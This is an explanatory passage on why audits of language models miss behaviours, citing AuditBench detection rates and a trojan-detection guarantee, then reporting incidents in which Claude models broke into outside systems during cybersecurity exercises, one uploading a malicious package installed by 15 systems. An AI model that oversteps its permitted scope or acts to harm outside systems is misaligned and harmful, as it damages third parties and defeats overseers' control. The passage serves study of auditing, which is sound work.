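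Repeating the search may not help much. If five searches with a 58% detection rate were independent, they would all miss a behaviour only about 1.3% of the time. HaTCh's guarantee multiplies probabilities in this way, but for a defined class of trojans and with independent rounds. Audits of language models, however, tend to miss the same things repeatedly. With ordinary chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. An average over both is a poor guide to how often the agent would find a third behaviour that nobody has planted. Taylor and colleagues, with ten models and one blue team, declined to estimate a detection rate.

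In 2026, Anthropic learned that a search of a real model had failed when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Anthropic had seen milder forms before, but its pre-release audit had not revealed anything so severe.

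The audit had not included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.
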